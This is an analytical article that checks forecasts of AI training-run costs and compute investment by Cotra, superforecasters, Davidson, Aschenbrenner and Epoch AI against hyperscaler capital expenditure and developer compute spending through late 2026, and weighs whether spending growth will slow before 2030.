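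The productivity estimate covers benefits to the whole economy, and AI companies would collect only part of them. Epoch AI values a 1% to 2% gain at trillions of dollars, which is right for the world but several times too high for the United States alone. In six of the seven studies it cites, AI tools made programmers 20% to 70% faster or more productive, but in the seventh, arguably the most thorough, the tools slowed them down by 20%. These studies tested tools much weaker than those of 2026.

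Some conclusions were firmer than in 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had shown that AI-generated data was useful in training, so a shortage of human-written text seemed less likely to stop growth. Developers had also begun to train models across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* later described how a 10 GW training run could use spare capacity at 23 gas power plants, with a 4,800-kilometre fibre network linking nearby data centres.

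Investment after 2028 remained the main uncertainty. Part of the argument was also circular, since Epoch AI expected investment to continue because AI would improve, and AI to improve because investment would pay for more computation. Investment and progress could sustain each other for years, as they had so far, but one disappointing generation of models would weaken both.

### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

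Two months before the first of these reports, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast spending directly. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, projects that the largest training cluster will keep growing tenfold every two years. He expected total AI investment to grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year.

| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Its price | Its power | All AI investment that year |
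|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

The prices are for buying a whole cluster, not for a single training run.

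His 2030 cluster is the same size as Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips one developer could use, so the number of chips isn't absurd. The power looks much harder to find, since the cluster would need more than a fifth of US electricity production. But his table assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, with no gain in chip efficiency. With Epoch AI's figures of 1.7 kilowatts for an H100 and a fourfold gain in efficiency, the cluster would need about 42 GW, just below the top of Epoch AI's range.

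Aschenbrenner argued that AI revenue would attract the investment. Revenue at the leading companies was doubling about every six months, and he extended this trend from about $2 billion a year in early 2024 to $10 billion in early 2025 and $100 billion at a single large technology company by mid-2026. To show that the last figure was possible, he suggested that a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paying subscribers might pay $100 a month for AI, bringing in about $140 billion a year. Once AI earned that much, he expected the large technology companies to "go all out", as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him, with each investing many hundreds of billions of dollars and one selling bonds on a similar scale. Axios noted that he invests in AI himself.

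He cited earlier investment booms as precedents. Between 1841 and 1850, private investment in British railways totaled about 40% of one year's British GDP, which he converted to $11 trillion over a decade for the United States today. Telecommunications companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001.

These examples show that private investors can fund very large projects before the returns arrive, but they support only the earlier part of his forecast. The railway boom corresponds to an average of $1.1 trillion a year, a level his curve passes in about 2027. His figure for 2030 is seven times higher, and that single year's spending would equal about three-quarters of the railways' ten-year total. AI companies can raise money worldwide, so the comparison with one country's GDP is somewhat too strict, but both booms ended in a crash. The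 large US technology firms' capital expenditure in 2025 was at least of the same order as the early part of his curve.

### Would anyone pay for it?

Even if suppliers could deliver everything in these forecasts, the companies buying it might not earn enough to keep paying. Unlike GATE's planner, they can't count the value that goes to their customers. Each cluster also costs several times more than the last, and developers have to order it before they know how much their current models will earn. The longer construction takes, the more they have to commit in advance, and Epoch AI separately argues on this basis that growth will slow.

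Whether developers could earn back this spending depends on the amount. Suppose a cluster lasts four years and a developer keeps half its revenue after paying its staff and the cost of serving users. A $200 billion cluster then needs $100 billion of revenue a year to pay for itself, before any interest or profit. That is less than a third of what OpenAI's revenue would be in 2030 if it doubled every year from 2025. On the same assumptions, the $8 trillion of investment in Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030 needs $4 trillion of revenue a year, nearly 7% of everything the world's workers earn. To fund that, investors would have to believe AI was about to replace a large amount of human labour and that its developers would keep much of the savings.

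Investors can fund the buildout in stages, using the revenue from each generation of models to decide whether to fund the next. A cluster is also less risky than a railway to a single town, because a developer disappointed by a training run can use the same chips to serve customers or rent them out. If Epoch AI is right that e-commerce sales took about a decade to match IT companies' 1999 investments, some investors in AI will also wait a long time for their returns.

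This reply works well for the next few years. In an August 2026 case study in Epoch AI's research collection *AI data centers*, Campbell Hutcheson argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. The reply is much weaker for a $1 trillion cluster, because the chips would keep their value only if other customers wanted that much computation, and they probably wouldn't if AI had disappointed its largest developer.

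Capacity may also fall behind schedule despite the spending. The Information reports that the most ambitious data centres are adding power capacity much more slowly than the announcements suggested. Even so, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year, slightly faster than the 2.1 times a year that the 2025 report expected for the power used by the largest training runs.

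## Whether the revisions kept pace with actual spending

By November 2026, the largest buyers of AI chips had published four years of accounts since the tournament closed. These accounts cover capital expenditure in detail but contain almost nothing about the cost of single training runs, which most of the forecasts were about. They therefore can't show whether Cotra or the superforecasters were right, and there is little other evidence on that question.

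### Capital expenditure up to late 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together invested just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that this was 84% more than a year earlier and also 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, which puts their 2024 total at about $250 billion. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which would mean their spending had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year since 2024.

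The growth rate is the same over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, the capital expenditure of these four companies and Oracle grew 70% a year after March 2023 and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025. At that rate, the 2023 total would have been about $170 billion.

All these totals depend on whether finance leases, long rentals that work much like purchases, are included. Some companies count them and others don't. Epoch AI counted both cash spending and new finance leases, which may be one reason its total for 2025 is so far above the $380 billion given by Wachter and Wachter. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, which also used company filings, found that the same five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up 118% from $105.8 billion a year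 earlier. Fitzgerald's growth figure is much lower, at 84%, and the treatment of leases probably explains part of the difference.

The companies also raised their spending plans during 2026. The table uses Fitzgerald's figures, except for Microsoft's quarterly spending, which comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

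| | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
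| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* reports that Alphabet had already raised its spending plan to around $190 billion before the July increase. Microsoft made a small cut in October because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut isn't evidence of weaker demand.

A simple trend predicted 2026 spending better than the companies' January plans did. Epoch AI calculated that if spending kept growing at 70%, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026. At the time, company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. By October, the four companies other than Oracle planned to spend so much that Oracle would need to spend only $30 billion to $50 billion for the total to match the trend.

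Even so, capital expenditure is a poor measure of the cost of training a model. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion went to its cloud business, and some of that was not for AI. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which it expects to use for seven to 40 years. Most of the money Alphabet spent in 2026 therefore pays for computation it will use in later years.

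### What developers paid for computing

Annual compute spending is closer to what the forecasters predicted, and it has grown much faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page listed an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI.

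Anthropic's third-quarter spending may overstate its normal rate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that half of it was for short-term capacity. Without that capacity, Anthropic would have spent about $5 billion, slightly more than its average of $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. Multiplying the third quarter by four gives close to $40 billion a year, but this assumes that Anthropic will keep renting at the same rate.

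The growth rate is less sensitive to whether short-term capacity is counted. Measured from the middle of 2023, Anthropic's spending grew about 4.3 times a year with that capacity and 3.4 times without it. Comparing the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026 avoids the problem. The company's IPO filing, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives $2.33 billion for the 2025 period and $8.95 billion for the 2026 period, a 3.8-fold increase.

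OpenAI's figures are rougher. Its computing costs were about $7 billion in 2024, and in *New AI Companies Data Hub*, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 to exceed $15 billion. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. That would mean spending grew by an average of 2.7 times a year from 2024 to 2026, a little below Epoch AI's figure of three.

Most of this money doesn't pay for final training runs. The GPT-4.5 run accounted for only about 6% of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024, and the rest paid for experiments, other models and serving users. OpenAI's total computing bill was about 17 times the cost of this run, whereas Cotra had assumed that a whole project would cost five times as much as its final run. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because OpenAI's bill covers several projects and the cost of serving all its customers.

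Tom's Hardware estimates that serving users accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. The rest, at least $5.93 billion, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides that sum between experiments and final training runs.

A company's largest training run can shrink while its compute budget grows. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's compute bill had at least doubled in the meantime. Anyone who inferred the cost of GPT-5 from the growth of that bill would have predicted an increase, when the cost probably fell.

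The forecasts treat better algorithms as a separate input from training-run spending. If a developer moves money from the final run to experiments, training-run spending falls, and anything the researchers discover appears in the forecast as algorithmic progress. A forecaster may then correctly predict that AI companies will spend far more on computation but attribute the effect to the wrong input.

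### Whether anyone trained a $1 billion model by 2025

Cotra expected spending on a single training run to reach $1 billion, but it probably didn't, if the cost means lost hardware value plus electricity. The most expensive run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4, at $500 million, and its summary gives the cost of the most advanced models as "hundreds of millions of dollars". Epoch AI uses 2023 dollars, in which Cotra's $1 billion, given in 2020 dollars, is nearly $1.2 billion. Grok 4 therefore cost a little over 40% of what she expected.

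A different costing method could change the answer. Cotra based her price of computation on chip rental prices, which give costs about twice as high on average as Epoch AI's preferred method, amortisation. If that average holds for Grok 4, the run cost about $1 billion in 2023 dollars, or roughly 85% of Cotra's figure. The amortised estimates are also accurate only to within a factor of three or four, so the run could have reached her figure, which is 2.4 times the amortised estimate for Grok 4.

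An unannounced run is also possible, most plausibly at OpenAI or Google. If OpenAI had put 6% of its 2025 compute bill into one run, as it did with GPT-4.5 the year before, the run would have cost about $900 million. The evidence on GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI didn't spend that share on its main model that year. Anthropic could much less easily have afforded a $1 billion run, which would have taken about three-quarters of the $1.31 billion it spent in the first half of 2025 on all computation other than serving paying customers.

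Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's prospectus as warning only that training runs may last weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars", which is too vague to show whether the revisions kept pace with actual spending.

A $1 billion training run is much more likely in 2026, since it would take only 2% of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to computing for the year. If training costs grew 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would have passed $1 billion in spring 2026 and Cotra's inflation-adjusted figure that summer. Her forecast for 2025 would then have been about a year early.

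### The forecasts against the record

The table compares each forecast with an estimate of the quantity it predicted. "Ahead" means actual spending was higher than the forecast or grew faster, and "behind" means the opposite. A predicted amount is "on track" if it is within a factor of two of the estimate, a generous threshold used because the cost estimates are rough.

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Observed | Actual spending |
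|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run, end of 2021 | $80 million | probably under $45 million | behind |
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run, 2025 | $1.2 billion (2023 dollars) | $500 million | behind |
| Cotra, 2020 | Growth in cost of largest run, up to 2025 | about 2.4 times a year | 2.4 times | on track |
| Cotra, 2020 | The same growth, after 2025 | 1.4 times a year | no estimate since Grok 4 | not testable |
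| Superforecasters, 2022 | Largest run by end of 2024 | $35 million | $400 million | ahead |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Largest run by end of 2030 | $100 million | $500 million by 2025 | ahead |
| Cottier's plain trend, 2023 | Largest run, start of 2025 | $60 million | $400 million | ahead |
| Cottier's view after weighing other people's, 2023 | Largest run, 2025 | $380 million | $500 million | on track |
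| Direct Approach defaults, 2023 | Largest run, 2025 | $110–220 million | $500 million | ahead |
| Davidson, 2023 | Growth in cost of largest run before wake-up | 1.9–2.2 times a year | 2.4 times | on track, slightly low |
| Hadshar, 2023 | Largest run, 2025 | $650 million | $500 million | on track |
| *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, 2024 | Largest run, mid-2025 | $310 million | $500 million | on track |
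| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | All AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | approaching $1 trillion | ahead |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Growth of the world's AI computing power | about 2.3 times a year | 2.6 times | on track |
| Crox, 2025 | Data centres for the leading systems of 2027 | $10 billion | due in 2027 | not testable |
| Epoch AI, 2024 and 2025 | Largest run, 2030 | 10²⁹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | due in 2030 | not testable |

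Some predicted values extend a forecaster's starting cost at the stated growth rate. The figure for AI 2027 spreads its tenfold increase evenly from early 2025 to December 2027. The table omits GATE because its $25 trillion is what a planner should invest, not a prediction of what companies would invest.

The $400 million observed for 2024 is the estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI paid for mostly in 2024 and released in February 2025. Even if that cost is assigned to 2025, the superforecasters' median was too low, since GPT-4 had already cost about $40 million. Aschenbrenner's forecast is the only one in the table that can be checked against capital spending, because he predicted total AI investment. Epoch AI describes AI capital expenditure as already approaching $1 trillion a year, about double his figure for 2026, so even the most aggressive spending forecast of 2024 has been too low so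 far.

Nearly every observed cost comes from Epoch AI, which also produced several of the forecasts. This makes the 2024 paper look somewhat more accurate than it should. If Epoch's method underestimates the cost of every run by half, the prediction and the observation are both too low by the same factor and still agree. Forecasts that estimated costs differently, such as Cotra's, don't have this advantage.

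### Errors of level, growth and timing

A forecast with the right growth rate but the wrong starting cost is wrong by the same factor every year. Cottier's plain trend is close to this case. If he had started from GPT-4's $40 million in mid-2022, his growth rate of 3.1 times a year would have given about $670 million for early 2025, somewhat higher than the actual cost. His fitted growth rate was therefore slightly too high, if anything, and his forecast was far too low only because the public record didn't include the largest run.

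The Direct Approach started from a reasonable cost but underestimated how fast spending would grow, so its forecast for 2025 was already too low by a factor of two to five. Errors in growth rates get worse with time, so this one would have been hard to notice in the first year.

The superforecasters underestimated both the level of spending and its growth. Their forecast for 2024 was too low by a factor of about eleven, equivalent to less than three years of growth at the measured rate. They then expected costs to double about every four years until 2030, while the measured trend doubles every nine or ten months. If that trend continues, the largest training run at the end of 2030 will cost about $76 billion, 760 times their median forecast.

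Cotra's spending path was too high in 2025, but after that it grows much more slowly than costs have been growing, so her errors partly cancel. If the cost of the largest training run rises 2.4-fold each year from Grok 4 onwards, it will overtake her path in early 2027. Her forecast would look almost perfect in a comparison made that year, but only because the two paths happened to cross then.

The timing of changes in growth is harder to judge. Cotra expected the slowdown to begin in 2025, but it hasn't appeared in capital expenditure or in what developers pay for computing, both of which have grown faster than 1.4 times a year since then. Spending on training runs could still have slowed without either of them slowing, as GPT-5 shows. Davidson's timing was more clearly wrong, because investment began growing fast before the point when investors react in his model.

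None of the training-cost forecasts anticipated how much the share of computing used for the final run could vary. That share is now a large part of the uncertainty. Even if a forecaster knew OpenAI's 2026 budget exactly, the largest run could cost anywhere from $1 billion, at 2% of the budget, to $3 billion, at 6%.

### Close on spending, far off on algorithms

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded in 2026 that Cotra and Davidson had been "pretty close" on willingness to spend and on the price of computation. Crox had found in 2025 that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because effective compute also includes improvements in algorithms.

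The factor of five is the actual yearly multiplier for effective compute divided by the model's. Measured in orders of magnitude a year, actual growth was about 2.7 times as fast as in the model. Separating the inputs shows that little of the difference comes from spending.

| Growth a year | Cotra, up to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, before wake-up | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run spending | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
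| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Algorithms | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 4.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 10.7 times |

The measured column uses Epoch AI's rates, which multiply to the 10.7 that Alexander gives. Crox's total is a little higher because he used slightly faster growth in physical computation. Cotra's first figure is the growth needed to get from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in mid-2025. Davidson's 1.1 for FLOP per dollar is the growth left in Crox's total of 2.5 after removing spending and algorithms.

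Measured in orders of magnitude, spending explains about a sixth of the difference for Davidson, and algorithms explain about three-fifths. Alexander's verdict on Davidson and Crox's criticism are therefore both fair.

How accurate Cotra's spending forecast looks depends on which of her growth rates is used. Her rate up to 2025 matches the measured one, so almost all the error in effective compute comes from algorithms. Her rate after 2025 is much too low if the measured trend continues, and would account for more than a third of that error. The earlier rate is the right one for judging her record so far, but her median date of 2052 depended mostly on the later one, which nobody can test yet. Her accuracy on spending until 2025 is therefore only modest evidence for the 2052 date.

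Cotra's figures were for whole training runs, so the measured rate of 2.4 is the fairer comparison. Alexander's definition of spending leaves out the length of runs. Removing the growth in length lowers the measured rate to about 1.7, which lies between Cotra's two rates and makes both look acceptable.

Alexander traces the error on algorithms to a single source. Cotra relied mainly on a study that retrained image-recognition models and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet. That amount halved about every 16 months, so algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year. She assumed a lower rate for a transformative system because researchers can't directly test their improvements on a system that doesn't exist. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

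Later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. By Alexander's account, matching AlexNet had become so easy that there was little left to improve, while progress on the most advanced systems was much faster. Cotra's adjustment made the error worse but didn't cause most of it, since even the unadjusted 1.7 was far below the 3.0 that Epoch AI later measured.

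He goes further and argues that correcting algorithms alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. The growth rates make this plausible up to 2025, when her inputs combined with the measured rate for algorithms give effective compute growing by a factor of 9.5 a year. That factor falls to 5.6 with her rate after 2025. The claim therefore holds better for milestones that need little more computation than developers could afford around 2025 than for distant ones.

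Spending may also have contributed to the faster algorithms. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and developers now spend several times more on experiments than on final training runs. If Cotra's 2022 argument about research investment was right, some of the error Alexander attributes to algorithms came from misjudging how much companies would spend on research.

### Where the extra chips came from

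In Davidson's default settings, about two-thirds of the growth in training-run spending before wake-up, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from reallocating existing chips to the largest run. The rest comes from increased spending on chips, which grows about 23% a year.

Sales of AI chips have grown much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Some of this growth comes from better chips. If FLOP per dollar improves by 35% to 49% a year, spending on AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 a year, about as fast as the large technology companies' capital expenditure. This growth in spending would account for 60% to 70% of the growth in training costs and leave 30% to 40% for reallocation, roughly the reverse of Davidson's split.

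This is an imperfect test because his model counts the whole semiconductor industry, and AI chips are only part of it. When a manufacturer switches a production line from phone chips to AI chips, AI chip sales rise but the industry's total capacity doesn't. Crox left Davidson's growth rate for chip spending unchanged for much the same reason.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that Davidson was right at first but less so later. Epoch AI found that AI chip sales grew even faster in 2023 than they have since. Chip factories take about two years to build, so the chips sold that year must have come from plants that already existed or were nearly finished when ChatGPT was released. By 2024, however, TSMC was expanding its packaging capacity by at least 30% a year, faster than Davidson assumed for chips in general.

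Growth was still rapid in late 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled because the newer chips were also faster. One quarter from one supplier is weak evidence about the industry, but shipping that many more chips requires either new capacity or a large shift away from other products.

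Developers have also been increasing their share of the market. OpenAI's compute spending has about tripled each year, so growth in AI chip sales explains roughly half of its expansion and its rising market share explains the other half. Developers' share could keep rising, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power still doesn't go to the leading developers.

The largest run also remains well below Davidson's limit of 10% of the world's chips. Even if OpenAI had half of all AI computing power and put 6% of it into one run, that run would use 3% of the world's AI chips and an even smaller share of all chips. Half is more than Epoch AI's estimate allows for the five best-equipped developers combined. Davidson's original settings, which reach the limit around 2029, fit this better than Crox's faster ones, which reach it around 2025.

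The balance between new chips and reallocated ones has little effect on when the transition to full automation comes in Davidson's model. When Crox raised the growth of chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, the transition came only about four months earlier.

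## Whether spending growth will slow before 2030

Hardly anyone expects OpenAI's computing bill to keep tripling each year through 2030. If it did, it would grow from the $50 billion planned for 2026 to about $4 trillion, nearly 4% of today's gross world product. Forecasters disagree about how soon and how sharply spending growth will slow, and how much that will affect when advanced AI arrives.

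### Larger projects take longer

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, makes a detailed case for an early slowdown. Lead time is the time from planning a project to releasing the model it produces. Edelman and Ho argue that it grows with the size of the project, because each step up in spending requires something that takes longer to build.

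| Developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | about zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

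Between the top and bottom rows, investment rises by four orders of magnitude and lead time by four to five years, or roughly one extra year for each tenfold increase in investment.

Edelman and Ho think investors won't order everything at once, because nobody knows how much the next systems will earn. Ordering in stages makes long waits matter more. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Scaling that up a thousandfold would cost at least $10 trillion, and the investor would lose most of the money if larger models turned out to earn little more. Scaling up tenfold first would reveal the same thing for $100 billion. Investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024.

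An investor who spends in stages has to wait for results at each stage, and larger stages mean longer waits. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. Edelman and Ho calculated that it would have a $1 trillion cluster around 2030 if that trend continued, but around 2035 with longer lead times.

Adding one year of lead time for each factor of ten delays the trillion-dollar cluster by about five years if the delay builds up over successive stages. Simply summing the added years gives a delay of 1.8 years, since $1 trillion is 1.8 factors of ten above $15 billion. Suppose instead that a developer at first needs one year to multiply its compute by 2.2, and each later 2.2-fold increase takes longer by the lead time added so far. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion then takes 10.2 years instead of 5.3. Growth falls to about 1.5 times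 a year when the stock reaches $150 billion, in early 2030, and to 1.3 times at $1 trillion. Edelman and Ho elsewhere give the increase in lead time as eight months per factor of ten and call four months plausible. The same calculation with those figures gives delays of only 3.2 and 1.6 years.

The delays build up like this only if developers wait for one data centre to earn money before ordering the next. A company that doesn't wait can have several under construction at once, and longer lead times then postpone each delivery without slowing growth nearly as much. Meta's Hyperion data centre, due in late 2029 or 2030, has a lead time of four to five years, so Meta committed to it long before it could know what the models trained there would earn. The staged calculation also implies that OpenAI's compute should have about doubled in the first year, whereas its spending is on course to triple.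 However, one year at the low end of the scale is weak evidence against an effect that grows with size, and Microsoft's suppliers did deliver capacity late in 2026.

Edelman and Ho expected spending growth to slow even after considering several ways to reduce delays. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money, and better benchmarks might let investors predict earnings without waiting for a release.

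Their argument concerns a developer's whole stock of compute. They thought the largest training run could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave it a larger share of that stock. This partly reconciles their view with Epoch AI's forecast, from about the same time, that training costs would grow two- to threefold a year until 2030. On the staged calculation, the stock grows about 13-fold in five years. If training costs double each year, they grow 32-fold, so the largest run's share would have to rise about 2.5-fold. OpenAI spent 6% of its computing bill on GPT-4.5, for example, and that share would have to rise to 15%. If costs grow 2.5-fold a year, it would have to reach almost half, which few developers could spare from experiments and serving customers.

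### How long money alone can buy more compute

A developer can avoid some of these delays by taking over chips that other companies are using. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion published by Oliver Habryka, covers how long this could last. In it, Cotra, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave median estimates of 13, 4 and 40 years, respectively, until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

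They called the room for such growth a compute overhang. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and thought there was about a 25% chance that AI could do the 99% of jobs by then. She thought progress would slow after that because developers would need new data centres, new chip factories and more of the machines used in those factories. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach the milestone before the overhang ran out.

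In 2022 Cotra associated spending of tens of billions of dollars with the 2040s, but a year later she expected it by 2026 or 2027. She seems to have overcorrected, since OpenAI's largest training run of 2026 is likely to cost only $1 billion to $3 billion. The price of a large cluster is closer to her figure, so she may have been speaking loosely and had that price in mind.

Erdil expected training runs to reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP in five to ten years, after which limits on supply would make further growth increasingly difficult. That still looks reasonable, and the range includes Epoch AI's later estimate of what suppliers could support by 2030. But his revenue forecast was much too low. He imagined that a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year in 2033, and Anthropic's revenue reached that rate by the spring of 2026.

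Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much of the overhang is left. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing fourfold a year, while the world's had roughly tripled in 2025. If the two companies' combined share starts at a fifth and grows by a third each year, as these rates imply, it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Google, Meta and xAI also want more chips, so the overhang would run out sooner.

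Beyond that point, the leading developers can grow only as fast as the industry. For their computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, AI capital expenditure would have to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, the amount Aschenbrenner forecast. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

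*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay about the computation used to train language models on text, gives a similar date. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's increase in training computation would take until about 2050.

Growth in total computing power would slow later than growth in spending, because old chips keep working. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute tripled in the past year and spending on chips then stays flat. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, the stock still grows about 1.9 times the next year and 1.6 times the year after, ignoring chips that wear out. A forecaster who watches only the total stock could therefore miss a fall in investment for a year or more.

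### The case for continued growth

Revenue has grown faster than either side expected. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Epoch AI considers the first-quarter pace almost certainly unsustainable, but the case for continued growth doesn't depend on it, because doubling once a year from $45 billion would still bring Anthropic's revenue to $720 billion in 2030.

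In a podcast recorded in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman, Epoch AI's director and its head of data, thought AI companies' combined revenue might plausibly double every year until 2030. But they expected growth in the computation used for the largest training runs to slow from five times a year to between 2.5 and 3 times a year, largely because the runs would stop getting longer. Even at that rate, they thought a run would reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade.

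Developers were also competing for chips in 2026. The hourly rental price of a chip had risen about 30% by May, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second. Higher prices show strong demand, but they also mean that part of the growth in spending buys no extra computation.

Plans for 2027 suggest that growth will continue at a similar pace. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double digits". If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, compared with about three times a year since 2023. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would pass $1.2 trillion in 2027 if it grew another 70%. But capital expenditure already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies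 leading the expansion, so they would have to earn or borrow much more to sustain that rate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

OpenAI's planned spending on compute through 2030 reportedly rose during 2026 from about $600 billion to $750 billion and then to $856 billion. These totals are uncertain, and OpenAI could revise them again, but the increases are evidence against an imminent slowdown. The totals also imply that growth will eventually slow. If they cover 2026 to 2030 and spending starts at $50 billion in 2026, it grows by an average of 1.45 times a year under the smallest plan and 1.65 times under the largest. If spending grows 2.5 times in 2027, in line with the forecast for power, it can grow only about 1.3 times a year after that under the $856 billion plan.

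On these figures, OpenAI's spending would grow about half as fast as it has been under the most expansive plan reported for the company. The two sides therefore disagree more about when spending growth will slow, in 2027 or closer to the end of the decade, than about whether it will slow before 2030.

### Five years at two growth rates

The effect of a slowdown on training-run spending depends on how gradual it is. The table shows two paths that start from Grok 4's estimated cost in 2025. On the first, the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of 2.5 every year. On the second, the annual growth factor falls in equal steps to 1.4, which Cotra assumed for the period after 2025.

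| Year | Steady growth | Cost of largest run | Slowing growth | Cost of largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | $0.5 billion | – | $0.5 billion |
| 2026 | 2.5 times | $1.3 billion | 2.5 times | $1.3 billion |
| 2027 | 2.5 times | $3.1 billion | 2.23 times | $2.8 billion |
| 2028 | 2.5 times | $7.8 billion | 1.95 times | $5.4 billion |
| 2029 | 2.5 times | $19.5 billion | 1.68 times | $9.1 billion |
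| 2030 | 2.5 times | $48.8 billion | 1.4 times | $12.7 billion |

The paths are hard to tell apart in 2027, when they differ by about 12%, much less than the error in any estimate of a run's cost. By 2030 the steady path is 3.8 times higher. If spending on the slower path keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, it will not reach $48.8 billion until 2034.

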